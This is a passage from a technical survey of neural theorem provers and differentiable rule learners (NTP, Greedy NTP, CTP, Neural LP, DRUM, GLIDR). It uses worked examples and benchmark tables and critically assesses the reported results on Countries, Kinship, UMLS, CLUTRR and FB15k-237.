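| Countries S2, area | 87.95 ± 2.8 | 87.40 ± 11.7 | 93.04 ± 0.4 |
| Countries S3, area | 48.44 ± 6.3 | 56.68 ± 17.6 | 77.26 ± 17.0 |
| Kinship, mean reciprocal rank | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Kinship, share ranked first | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Nations, mean reciprocal rank | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
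| Nations, share ranked first | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| UMLS, mean reciprocal rank | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| UMLS, share ranked first | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The plain NTP beat ComplEx on S3, where chaining matters most, but its 8-point lead is much smaller than its standard deviation of 17.6 over ten runs. On Kinship it did far worse than ComplEx. Rocktäschel and Riedel concluded that good vectors are hard to learn from unification alone.

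NTPλ did better than ComplEx on all three Countries tasks. It led by 29 points on S3, which is good evidence that chaining facts helped, since the prover made the final predictions. On Kinship, joint training raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.60 to 0.80, about the same as ComplEx alone, so much of the gain may have come from better vectors. Rocktäschel and Riedel write that their model outperformed ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases. That holds for the share of test facts ranked first, but of the three datasets measured by mean reciprocal rank, NTPλ led only on UMLS.

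Conference reviewers of Rocktäschel and Riedel's paper objected that ComplEx was the only competitor and that the datasets were small. One doubted that modest improvements in link prediction justified such an elaborate method, and two complained that a paper about theorem proving contained no proofs of mathematical theorems. The S3 result is also no longer strong, since DeepSoftLog later scored 97.90 with the same rule templates.

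Rocktäschel and Riedel considered readable rules a major advantage of the NTP. On Countries, NTPλ learned the three rules in the table of tasks above, with confidences of 0.90 for S1, 0.63 for S2 and 0.32 for S3. On UMLS, it learned that three relations are transitive: "isa" (confidence 0.77), "interacts_with" (0.88) and "derivative_of" (0.71). The rule for "isa" is isa(X, Y) ← isa(X, Z), isa(Z, Y). The next table gives examples from the other two datasets, including Kinship, whose relation names are hidden.

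| Dataset | Learned rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | term15(X, Y) ← term5(Y, X) | 0.98 |
| Kinship | term18(X, Y) ← term18(Y, X) | 0.97 |
| Kinship | term4(X, Y) ← term4(Y, X) | 0.86 |
| Kinship | term12(X, Y) ← term10(X, Z), term12(Z, Y) | 0.73 |
| Nations | blockpositionindex(X, Y) ← blockpositionindex(Y, X) | 0.68 |
| Nations | expeldiplomats(X, Y) ← negativebehavior(X, Y) | 0.46 |
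| Nations | negativecomm(X, Y) ← commonbloc0(X, Y) | 0.38 |
| Nations | intergovorgs3(X, Y) ← intergovorgs(Y, X) | 0.38 |

The rules the NTP learned on Countries are exactly the ones the tasks require, but the templates had already supplied their shapes, including a rule with three body atoms that only S3 received. The NTP had to discover which relations to put in them, and Countries has only two. The rule for S3 has a confidence of just 0.32, so no proof that uses it can score higher. It can still be useful because the test depends on the order of the scores, not their size.

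Some of the other rules are less convincing. The "isa" rule is correct by definition, since the relation is transitive. The rule about diplomats seems to have the implication backwards, because expelling diplomats is negative behaviour but most negative behaviour does not involve expelling anyone. In later tests on artificial data, de Jong and Sha found that the NTP usually failed to recover planted rules with more than one body atom.

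### Limits of the design

The NTP has no negation. It also has no function symbols, so it cannot handle lists or other terms of unlimited size. It can learn only rules whose shapes a person has supplied, and its proofs cannot go beyond a fixed depth.

Rocktäschel and Riedel also prevented infinite loops by stopping a proof from using the same rule twice, which rules out most recursion. On the four-point chain, ∂ILP derives q(a, d) by applying its recursive rule twice, a proof the NTP could not construct at any depth. The check made no difference in the 2017 experiments, because depth 2 already limited each proof to one rule. S3 therefore needed a template with three body atoms, even though applying the S2 rule twice would reach the same conclusion.

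The NTP still has uses. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *AGEL-Comp*, use one to check the plans of a language-model agent. They write that it provides "a provable guarantee" that a plan is valid according to the agent's learned world model. But soft unification weakens any such guarantee, because a high score may mean only that two different predicates have similar vectors, as when Mona scored as highly as Abe in the grandpa example.

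In the NTP, closeness between vectors replaces exact matching. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) instead uses exact unification to determine which vectors should be close. It gives each whole atom a vector and trains the vectors so that atoms that unify exactly are close together and atoms that do not are far apart.

Soft unification also makes proving computationally demanding. Prolog can abandon a proof at the first mismatch, but in the NTP almost every pair of atoms matches to some degree. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (2018) notes that the NTP must compare a query such as grandpa(abe, bart) with every fact in the knowledge base, and every atom in a rule's body multiplies the number of possible proofs.

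## Pruning the proofs a neural prover must consider

Suppose a knowledge base has 1,000 facts and the rule grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y). For the query grandfather(abe, bart), Prolog looks up Abe's children. If it finds three, it makes three more look-ups to check whether each is a parent of Bart, and drops every branch that matches no fact. In the NTP, all 1,000 facts match father(abe, Z) to some degree. Each match binds Z to a constant, and all 1,000 facts then match the second atom to some degree. The rule alone therefore gives the query 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 proofs.

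With one more level of depth, rules can also prove the body atoms. If one rule of the same shape applies to each atom, each atom has 1,000 proofs from facts and 1,000,000 from the rule. With two such atoms, the query has 1,001,000² proofs, or about a trillion.

Nearly all of this work is wasted, because the query's score comes from a single proof and only that proof contributes a gradient. Rocktäschel and Riedel already avoided some of it by keeping only the best few matches for a rule's first body atom, but their program still had to compare the atom with every fact to find those matches.

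### Keeping only the nearest facts

When a single fact proves a query, the best proof uses the fact nearest to the query. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* therefore used nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest vectors in a large collection, usually without measuring the distance to each one. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea into Greedy NTP, which keeps only the k nearest facts for each atom. The table counts the proofs of one query with 1,000 facts and one two-atom rule at each level.

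| Depth | All facts | 10 nearest facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (facts only) | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,001,000 | 110 |
| 3 | about 1,000,000,000,000 | 12,110 |

Pruning is a close approximation because a proof's score is the minimum of its match scores, and a query's score is the maximum over its proofs. Later matches can't raise the score of a proof that begins with a poor match, so the dropped proofs are mostly bad ones. Dropping a proof also changes neither the query's score nor the gradient unless it was the best proof. If the scores were summed instead, many dropped proofs with small scores could together make a large difference.

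The approximation can still miss the best proof, because the nearest fact for the first atom may leave a second atom that has no close match. Suppose that the facts include father(abe, herb), parent(abe, homer) and parent(homer, bart), and that k is 1. For father(abe, Z), the nearest fact is father(abe, herb), an exact match that binds Z to herb. The second atom becomes parent(herb, bart). If its nearest fact is parent(homer, bart) and the similarity of herb and homer is 0.30, the rule scores 0.30. The second-nearest fact for the first atom, parent(abe, homer), has a similarity of 0.61, but it binds Z to homer, so the second atom matches parent(homer, bart) exactly and the rule would score 0.61. With k = 2, the program finds this proof.

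The search can also miss the best fact because of how it measures distance. It is exact if each atom has a single vector and similarity depends on the distance between whole vectors. The original NTP instead compares the predicate and the two constants separately and uses the worst match as the score. Suppose that one fact differs from the query only in its predicate, by 0.6, and another differs by 0.4 in all three positions. With the three vectors joined end to end, the distances are 0.6 and √(3 × 0.4²) = 0.69, so the first fact is nearer. But the NTP would give the first fact a lower score, e^(−0.6) = 0.55, than the second, e^(−0.4) = 0.67.

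Greedy NTP also selects rules, by keeping those whose heads are closest to the goal. This is a heuristic, because the prover may be unable to prove the body of a rule with a close head, and a rule with a slightly more distant head may lead to a much better proof.

### What Greedy NTP achieved

The vectors change during training, so the search index goes out of date. Minervini and colleagues rebuilt it only every ten batches, assuming that small changes rarely alter which facts are nearest. On WN18, a knowledge base drawn from the dictionary-like database WordNet, the unpruned NTP ran out of memory, while Greedy NTP could train. They reported a saving of several orders of magnitude.

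They also replaced the free vectors of the NTP's unknown predicates with weighted averages of the known predicates' vectors, using softmax to set the weights, a method they call attention. With 26 known predicates and vectors of length 100, each unknown predicate needs 26 trainable numbers instead of 100.

The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Countries and the mean reciprocal rank for the other datasets.

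| Dataset | NTP | Greedy NTP | Greedy NTP with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | 90.83 | 99.98 | 100.0 |
| Countries S2 | 87.40 | 90.82 | 93.48 |
| Countries S3 | 56.68 | 87.70 | 91.27 |
| Kinship | 0.35 | 0.719 | 0.759 |
| Nations | 0.61 | 0.658 | 0.645 |
| UMLS | 0.80 | 0.841 | 0.857 |

The NTP's scores on the last three datasets are lower than in the 2017 paper because, as Minervini and colleagues explain in a footnote, the original evaluation function was wrong and inflated the results. In the 2018 comparison, pruning appeared to reduce the score on UMLS from 0.88 to 0.76. *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* suggested that its approximate search had missed the closest facts, but part of the drop may have come from the inflated baseline.

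Pruning saved time, and Greedy NTP also beat the full NTP on every dataset. On larger knowledge bases, its performance depended on whether simple rules could answer the queries. On WN18, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.942, the same as ComplEx's. Many facts in WN18 also appear in reverse, so a rule such as has_part(X, Y) ← part_of(Y, X) can answer queries about them directly. On WN18RR, a version without these inverse relations, Greedy NTP scored 0.434 and ComplEx 0.440.

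FB122, which has 91,638 facts about 9,738 entities, allows a more direct comparison because its test set separates facts that follow from a known list of rules from those that don't. On the 6,186 facts that follow from the rules, Greedy NTP scored 0.977 without seeing the list, and ComplEx scored 0.887. On the other 5,057, Greedy NTP scored 0.313 and ComplEx scored 0.329, so Greedy NTP's overall lead came entirely from facts that rules can derive.

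Greedy NTP can also use sentences as facts. From "London is located in the UK", the program takes the two entities as arguments and the words between them as a new predicate. The predicate's vector is the average of its word vectors, so similar phrases start out close together. To test this, Minervini and colleagues replaced some of the training facts in Countries with sentences that people had written. Averaging word vectors gave better rankings than treating each phrase as an unrelated symbol, especially when sentences had replaced many facts. One learned rule was:

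```
locatedIn(X, Y) ← "X is a neighboring state to Z"(X, Z), "Z is located in Y"(Z, Y)
```

However, averaging ignores word order, so "X is located in Y" and "Y is located in X" receive the same vector.

### Generating rules for each goal

Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, replaced the search through stored rules with a small trainable network. Their system, the Conditional Theorem Prover (CTP), takes the vector of the current goal's predicate and produces a rule for that goal. In the simplest version, the network consists of three linear functions:

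```
x = vector of the goal's predicate
h = W₀x + b₀        p = W₁x + b₁        q = W₂x + b₂
rule:  h(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)
```

Here h, p and q are the vectors of the rule's three predicates. A person still fixes the positions of the variables, and training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b.

For example, let the goal be grandparent(abe, bart), with the facts parent(abe, homer) and parent(homer, bart). Suppose that grandparent has the vector (1, 0) and parent has (0, 1), that every b is zero, and that W₀ leaves a vector unchanged. The other two matrices are:

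```
W₁ = | 0.1  0.3 |        W₂ = | 0.0  0.4 |
     | 0.8  0.5 |             | 0.9  0.2 |
```

Multiplying a matrix by (1, 0) gives the matrix's first column, so p is (0.1, 0.8) and q is (0, 0.9). The head vector h is (1, 0), which matches the goal exactly, and this match binds X to abe and Y to bart. The first subgoal is p(abe, Z). The distance from p to parent is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, so the subgoal matches parent(abe, homer) with a similarity of 0.80, which binds Z to homer. The second subgoal, q(homer, bart), matches parent(homer, bart) with a similarity of 0.90. The proof's score is the lowest similarity, 0.80. If the goal is true, training changes W₁ to bring p closer to parent.

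The goal parent(abe, homer) would pick out the second columns instead and produce different subgoals. One set of matrices can therefore hold many rules, but only one for each goal predicate. If a relation has several definitions, a CTP needs several of these networks, which are called reformulators. In a second version, the network outputs a weighted average of known predicates. In a third, it outputs a weighted average of stored rules, which are easier to inspect.

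On Nations, the CTP generated two rules for each goal, whereas the NTP had to try sixty. The CTP's mean reciprocal rank was 0.709, against 0.658 for Greedy NTP. On Kinship and UMLS, the two systems' scores differed by less than 0.01 when Greedy NTP used attention.

### Longer chains on CLUTRR

CLUTRR is a collection of artificial family stories that tests whether a model can combine rules in longer chains than it saw in training. A model might train on chains of two or three relations, such as "the sister of the father of X", and then have to name the relationship between the two people at the ends of a chain of ten. *CLUTRR* (2019) found that every model tested became less accurate as the chains grew.

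Minervini and colleagues gave their models the relations as a graph, so the models did not have to read the stories. They plotted their results, and *R5* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists the numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs. The models in the last column also trained on chains of four.

| Model | 4 relations | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10, trained on 2 to 4 |
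|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, linear | 98 | 97 | 94 | 89 | 95 |
| CTP, average of predicates | 99 | 99 | 94 | 90 | 91 |
| CTP, stored rules | 97 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 90 |
| Greedy NTP | 49 | 38 | 32 | 31 | 52 |
| LSTM | 98 | 88 | 81 | 75 | 78 |
| Convolutional network | 95 | 89 | 76 | 70 | 92 |
| Graph attention network | 91 | 54 | 54 | 45 | 68 |

The LSTM and the convolutional network are standard sequence networks, and the graph attention network works directly on the graph. After training on the shortest chains, the CTPs beat the best of these networks by at least 14 points on chains of length ten. But when the training data included chains of length four, the convolutional network reached 92%, higher than two of the three CTPs.

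Greedy NTP performed worst. It could not fit even the training data well, while the CTPs reached nearly perfect training accuracy in fewer than 300 steps. Minervini and colleagues suggest that keeping only the top k rules caused this, because a rule outside the top k receives no gradient.

Later work weakens the CTP result. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it. In *Learning Proof Path Selection Policies in Neural Theorem Proving*, Morris, Minervini and Blunsom (2022) trained CTPs on chains of length two to four. With five reformulators, accuracy at length ten averaged 75% over 30 random starting points and reached 86% in the best run, compared with the 91% originally reported for this version.

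CTPs also did less well on GraphLog, a harder benchmark whose artificial worlds each have their own rules and include contradictory examples. Lu and colleagues ran the published CTP code on ten worlds, and its accuracy ranged from 51% to 79%. Their system, R5, scored higher on all ten. R5 uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful sequences of choices, to decide which two neighbouring relations to merge next. On CLUTRR, R5 still scored 97% on chains of length ten after training on chains of length two and three.

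CLUTRR is now nearly solved for models that receive the graph. The network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) answers every story of five to ten relations correctly and misses only nine shorter stories, for which the benchmark's rules give two answers. But success on CLUTRR is limited evidence of reasoning ability. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) points out that a model can solve it by picking one path between two people and combining the relations along it, whereas other problems require evidence from several paths.

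Reading the stories is now the harder part. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses inductive logic programming to learn rules for combining relations, then uses those rules to check and repair a language model's reasoning steps. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes a method of this kind that, with GPT-5.4, gives the correct answer for 75% of stories with eight to ten relations.

### Learning which proofs to follow

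A CTP with several reformulators must again consider too many proofs, because each reformulator starts a new branch at every step. With n reformulators, m atoms in each rule body and depth d, the number of subgoals grows as (nm)^d. Five reformulators with two atoms each give 100,000 subgoals at depth 5, which the longest CLUTRR chains can require. Morris and colleagues needed 16.7 hours to evaluate one such model on the test set of length-ten chains.

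They therefore trained a second network to choose k of the n reformulators for each subgoal. Choosing three of five would reduce the 100,000 subgoals to 6⁵ = 7,776. The choice is discrete, so they trained this network by reinforcement learning. The reward for choosing a reformulator is the score of the best proof it leads to, and training makes choices with high rewards more likely.

Morris and colleagues compared each version with a CTP that had only k reformulators. Of the four combinations they tried, only choosing three of five improved accuracy. It was more accurate on eight of nine chain lengths, but the difference was statistically significant on only three. At length ten, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.7%. Random choices of three from five had scored only 30%, so the network had learned to choose better than chance, but a CTP that used all five reformulators averaged 75%. A model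 that chose three of eight was faster than one that used all eight, but the time spent choosing made it slower than one with only three.

More recent work prunes proofs in systems that match symbols exactly and use vectors only to score the atoms. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (2025) limits the depth of a proof and the number of atoms in each rule body that are not known facts. Deeper proofs were necessary on versions of the Countries dataset built to need several steps, but helped little on larger datasets. On WN18RR, going from depth 1 with only known facts to depth 2 with one unknown atom per rule raised the best model's mean reciprocal rank from 0.442 to 0.456, but did not improve another model's. The best model's training time rose from 7 hours to 21.

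*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to choose every step of an exact proof, including when to abandon the proof. The reward for a completed proof is +1 if the query is true and −1 if it is false. On a dataset of family relations, the system evaluated 12,334 ground rules, while the depth-limited method evaluated 18,071 at depth 1 and 181,095 at depth 3. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.986, against 0.968 for RotatE, the link prediction model whose scores it starts from. On WN18RR, DeepProofLog scored 0.834 and RotatE scored 0.833.

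A learned guide can also fail completely when there are too many possible proofs. When Jiao and colleagues tried the digit-addition task with two 100-digit numbers, the version that learned from sampled proofs got none of the test sums right, while an exact version that covered all the proofs got 37.8% right.

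## Learning rules as products of matrices over a knowledge graph

Guided provers still build proofs one step at a time. When a rule's body forms a chain, as in "a parent of a parent", a program can follow all possible proofs at once by multiplying matrices.

Take a family of four in which Abe is a parent of Homer, and Homer is a parent of Bart and Lisa. The matrix M for the parent relation has a 1 wherever the person in the row is a parent of the person in the column:

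```
         abe  homer  bart  lisa
abe       0     1      0     0
homer     0     0      1     1
bart      0     0      0     0
lisa      0     0      0     0
```

The rule grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y) corresponds to the product M × M. Its entry for X and Y is the sum of M[X, Z] × M[Z, Y] over every person Z. A term is 1 only if parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y) are both in the graph, so the sum counts the two-step paths from X to Y. The product has a 1 for Abe and Bart and for Abe and Lisa, and zeros elsewhere.

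Entries can also exceed 1. Swapping the rows and columns of M gives Mᵀ, the matrix for "is a child of". The product M × Mᵀ counts the paths from a person to a child and then to one of that child's parents. Its entry for Homer and Homer is 2, because one path runs through Bart and the other through Lisa.

The program can answer a single query without computing the whole matrix product. To find Abe's grandchildren, it starts with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), which marks Abe. Multiplying it by M gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which marks Homer, and multiplying by M again gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which marks Bart and Lisa.

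Cohen (2016) introduced this way of compiling rules in *TensorLog*. In one example, an uncle is defined as a parent's brother or an aunt's husband. TensorLog turns each of these two rules into a pair of multiplications and adds the results. Facts and rules can have weights other than 1, and gradient descent can adjust all of these weights, but a person still has to write the rules.

### Mixing relations at each step

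*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, which builds on TensorLog but also learns the rules. At each step, it multiplies by a weighted average of all the relations' matrices instead of one relation's matrix. Training adjusts these attention weights. With 237 relations, there are about 13 million possible chains of three atoms, but three steps need only 3 × 237 = 711 weights.

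These weights alone would make every rule the same length. Neural LP therefore stores the vector from each step and has a second set of weights, memory attention, for mixing the stored vectors. If M_k is the matrix of relation k, a the weights on relations and b the weights on stored vectors, the calculation is:

```
u_0 = the vector that marks X
for t = 1 to T:
    input = sum over s < t of  b_t[s] × u_s
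    u_t   = input × (sum over k of  a_t[k] × M_k)
answer = sum over s ≤ T of  b_T+1[s] × u_s
```

Suppose the family graph also records that Bart and Lisa are siblings, and the query is grandparent(abe, Y) with T = 2. Let the weights be:

- Step 1: 0.8 on parent and 0.2 on sibling.
- Step 2: 0.7 on parent and 0.3 on sibling, with an input of 0.1 × u_0 + 0.9 × u_1.
- Answer: 0.05 × u_0 + 0.15 × u_1 + 0.8 × u_2.

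| Vector | Abe | Homer | Bart | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u_1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Input to step 2 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| u_2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

Bart and Lisa rank first. If Bart is the known answer, the loss is −ln 0.403 = 0.91, and training reduces it by moving weight towards parent at both steps. Neural LP trains only on true facts. Because it uses softmax, increasing one relation's weight leaves less for the others, as with the weights on pairs of rules in ∂ILP.

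Multiplying the weights along a route gives the confidence of the corresponding rule. The correct rule, parent followed by parent, has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.403. The incorrect rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Y's sibling still has a confidence of 0.173.

A recurrent network, called the controller, produces the weights. At each step it receives a vector for the query relation and updates its internal state, which determines the weights on the relations. It computes the memory weights by comparing this state with its earlier states. The same controller handles every query relation, and it can also take a question in English. On a set of questions about films, Neural LP answered 94.6% correctly, compared with 93.9% for the best earlier system, though most of the rules it learned there had only one relation.

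Neural LP has no embeddings for entities, so its rules can be applied to entities that were not in the training data. Yang and colleagues tested this on FB15k-237, a set of general facts with 14,541 entities and 237 relations, by removing every training query that involved an entity appearing in the test queries. Neural LP ranked the correct answer in its top ten for 28.0% of test queries, compared with 0.5% for TransE, a link prediction model that needs a trained vector for each entity.

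Yang and colleagues put three quarters of the training facts into the matrices and used the remaining quarter as queries, so that a query could not match itself. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) object that such a split wastes training data.

### Why wrong rules share the credit

Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, found a flaw in these products of weights. Cohen's two rules for uncles, with the arguments in the order used here, are:

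```
uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
uncle(X, Y) ← husband(X, Z), aunt(Z, Y)
```

Suppose that step 1 puts 0.6 on brother and 0.4 on husband, and step 2 puts 0.6 on parent and 0.4 on aunt. Leaving out the memory weights, which are the same for all four combinations, the confidences are:

| | then parent | then aunt |
|---|---|---|
| brother | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| husband | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The top-left and bottom-right rules are correct. The other two are wrong because the husband of a parent is usually the father, and the brother of an aunt often is too. Both wrong rules have a higher confidence than the second correct rule.

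Changing the weights can't solve the problem. The product of the two correct rules' confidences always equals the product of the two wrong rules' confidences (0.0576 here), so at least one wrong rule must have a confidence no lower than the weaker correct rule's.

A table in which every entry is a row weight times a column weight has rank one. For rules with three atoms, the confidences fill a three-dimensional array, or tensor, which is also limited to rank one. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that any two rules of the maximum length are linked by a series of rules in which each differs from the previous one by a single atom, and none has a lower confidence than the less confident of the two.

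Their system, DRUM, adds up several such products, each with its own weights. In the example, one product can put all its weight on brother and parent, and another on husband and aunt. With total weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is:

| | then parent | then aunt |
|---|---|---|
| brother | 0.6 | 0 |
| husband | 0 | 0.4 |

One product per rule is always enough to represent a set of rules exactly, but DRUM used only three or four products in its experiments. It also replaces memory attention with an extra relation that leaves the vector unchanged, so a rule can skip a step.

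The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank for rules of up to three atoms. The Family dataset has 3,007 people and 12 relations.

| | Family | UMLS | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| DRUM, one product | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| DRUM, four products | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

DRUM did better with four products than with one on every dataset. Even with one product, it beat Neural LP on Family and UMLS, so some of its lead came from other changes, such as a controller that reads the steps in both directions. DRUM was also much faster than the NTP, taking 1.2 minutes on Kinship compared with more than eight hours.

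To compare the rules themselves, Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read each system's rules in order of confidence and mark the first wrong one. The students didn't know which system had produced which list.

| Relation | Correct rules before the first error, Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

This supports the rank-one argument, although the test was small, with only three relations and two readers. Rules also seem to have counted as correct when they were only roughly correct. For example, DRUM's top rule for "brother" is that a nephew of your uncle is your brother, but he may be your cousin.

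On larger graphs, DRUM's advantage depends on how the evaluation treats ties. Rules produce many ties because every entity that no path reaches scores zero. If the correct answer ties with nine others for the top score, a lenient evaluation program gives it a reciprocal rank of 1, whereas averaging over all possible orders of the tied entities gives 0.29. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *RNNLogic*, reran both systems and averaged in this way. On FB15k-237, DRUM had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.238 and Neural LP 0.237, while Sadeghian and colleagues had reported 0.343 and 0.24. DRUM still led by 0.03 on Kinship and 0.07 on UMLS.

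### What a chain cannot express

Neural LP and DRUM add up chains, so either of two chains can support an answer, but a rule can't require both. Full siblings, for example, share a father and a mother:

```
full_sibling(X, Y) ← father(Z, X), father(Z, Y), mother(W, X), mother(W, Y)
```

One chain connects X to Y through a shared father, and another connects them through a shared mother. If each chain has weight 1, full siblings score 2 and half-siblings score 1, so full siblings rank first, but half-siblings still rank above people who share neither parent. TensorLog accepts rule bodies that branch like a tree, but not a body that requires both a shared father and a shared mother, because its links form a loop. Neural LP kept only the chains.

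A matrix has only rows and columns, so it can't represent a relation with three arguments, such as gave(abe, watch, bart).

The program also lacks recursion. A relation may appear in both the head and the body of a rule, but the program looks up every body atom among the stored facts and never reuses its own conclusions. With T = 3, a mixture of chains with one, two and three p-steps gives the right answers on ∂ILP's four-point chain. On a ten-point chain, the same mixture would miss every connection of more than three steps, whereas ∂ILP only has to run for more rounds.

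### Rules shaped like graphs

*GLIDR* removes the restriction to chains. Each rule has a fixed number of variables and one slot for each pair of them, so a rule with four variables has six slots. Each slot holds a weighted mixture of all the relations, their inverses, and a relation "true" that links every entity to every other. A slot with all its weight on "true" places no constraint on its two variables, so a rule need not use every slot.

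For each variable, GLIDR keeps a vector of values between 0 and 1 that measure how well each entity fits in that variable's place. Suppose the query is full_sibling(homer, herb), where Abe is the father of both men, Mona is Homer's mother and Gaby is Herb's. X starts with a 1 for Homer only and Y with a 1 for Herb only, while Z and W start with a 1 for everyone. The program then passes the vectors through the slots:

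| From | To | Entities that fit |
|---|---|---|
| X | Z, the father | Abe |
| X | W, the mother | Mona |
| Z | Y | Homer, Herb |
| W | Y | Homer |

Whenever a vector arrives for a variable, the program compares it with the variable's current vector and keeps the smaller value for each entity. Herb is not among Mona's children, so his value for Y drops to 0, and no entity has a value above 0 for Y. The program finds the largest value in each variable's vector, and the rule's score is the smallest of these, which is 0. If the last slot still had a weight of 0.2 on "true", the score would be 0.2. In practice, the program passes the vectors forwards and backwards for a fixed number of rounds.

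This method is exact for rules without loops. It also works for full siblings, because the query fixes X and Y, which breaks the loop. If a loop runs through variables that the query leaves open, GLIDR can accept a false rule body, because each link may hold for some choice of entities even though no single choice satisfies them all.

GLIDR still doesn't support recursion or relations with three arguments. It also can't require two relations between the same two variables, because it has only one slot per pair. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a rule: X is a citizen of Y if X lives in Y and works in Y.

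The richer rules also take more computation to apply. Neural LP scores every possible answer to a query in one pass, but GLIDR has to test each pair of entities separately. Ranking the answers for FB15k-237 took GLIDR about 40 hours on four A100 GPUs.

### How well the richer rules predict

The table gives the percentage of test queries for which the correct answer ranked first, as *GLIDR* reports it. RNNLogic, Qu and colleagues' own system, uses one network to propose chains and a separate model to weigh them. NCRL, a neural learner, builds chains from shorter pieces.

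| Learner | Family | Kinship | UMLS | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 80.1 | 16.7 | 33.2 | 17.3 |
| DRUM | 91.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 | 25.5 |
| RNNLogic, without embeddings | 79.2 | 49.5 | 63.0 | 20.8 |
| NCRL | 85.2 | 49.0 | 65.9 | 20.9 |
| GLIDR | 93.2 | 73.5 | 87.8 | 18.6 |

The figures for the other learners come from several papers with different test conditions. Neural LP's low scores on Kinship and UMLS are from Qu and colleagues, who trained on only 30% of the facts. Sadeghian and colleagues used more training data and measured 46% and 58%. DRUM's 25.5% on FB15k-237 is the figure originally reported. Qu and colleagues measured 17.4% with fair tie-breaking, which GLIDR also uses, so GLIDR may be slightly ahead of DRUM on that dataset.

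GLIDR's own scores are also inconsistent. Its mean reciprocal rank on UMLS is 0.81, but if 87.8% of the answers ranked first, those answers alone would bring the mean to 0.878. The same contradiction appears on Kinship and Family, so the two measures can't come from the same rankings. By mean reciprocal rank, GLIDR clearly leads the other rule learners only on Kinship, with 0.72 against 0.64. It roughly ties with DRUM on UMLS and trails it on Family, 0.90 to 0.95.

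GLIDR was tested with noise that replaced the relation in a random share of both the training facts and the background facts, whereas ∂ILP's test left the background facts intact. GLIDR's accuracy on the three smaller datasets fell only slightly until about half the facts were wrong. However, the errors were spread across many relations. Kinship has 25 relations, so when half the facts are wrong, the true relation still accounts for 50% of the facts about a given kind of pair and each false one for only about 2%. No other learner was tested this way, so the results don't show that GLIDR handles noise better than Neural LP or DRUM.

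Learners that do not train through differentiable inference did better in a more recent comparison. Cheng and colleagues ran 16 earlier systems alongside their own, GRiD, which generates graph-shaped rules with a diffusion model and improves them by reinforcement learning. AnyBURL, a symbolic program that samples paths from the graph and generalises them into rules, had a higher mean reciprocal rank than Neural LP and DRUM on each of the five datasets that all three completed. On FB15k-237, AnyBURL scored 0.413, against 0.242 for Neural LP and 0.229 for DRUM.

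Cheng and colleagues' comparison on Kinship and UMLS may be unfair to Neural LP. They describe the conditions as identical, but their scores for Neural LP, 0.302 on Kinship and 0.484 on UMLS, almost exactly match those of Qu and colleagues, who used a third as much training data.

The experiments also tested whether graph-shaped rules help when the total number of rules is held constant. On WN18RR, chains alone scored 0.387, graph-shaped rules alone 0.316, and a combination 0.451. Graph-shaped rules are more selective, so they apply to fewer queries. The combination usually worked best when graph-shaped rules contributed 10% to 20% of the score.

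## Memory cost, rule templates and richer rule languages

Neural LP and DRUM can learn from graphs with thousands of entities, but they don't learn recursive rules or invent predicates. ∂ILP does both, at a high price in memory. Evans and Grefenstette give two formulas for the largest costs. Let n be the number of ground atoms (including ⊥), T the number of rounds, C the number of constants, and R the number of rule pairs, added up over all the predicates that the system learns:

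```
valuations for every pair and round:     2 × n × T × R
body-atom values and their products:     3 × n × C × R
```

The second formula covers the computation inside the rule functions. For each ground atom and each choice of the extra variable Z, the program stores three numbers: the values of two body atoms and their product.

The four-point chain has two predicates, 464 rule pairs and three rounds. Each predicate takes two arguments, so n is 2C² + 1. The table shows how the costs rise if the chain gets longer and nothing else changes.

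| Constants | Ground atoms | First formula | Second formula | Memory for the second, at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 91,872 | 183,744 | 0.7 megabytes |
| 10 | 201 | 559,584 | 2,797,920 | 11 megabytes |
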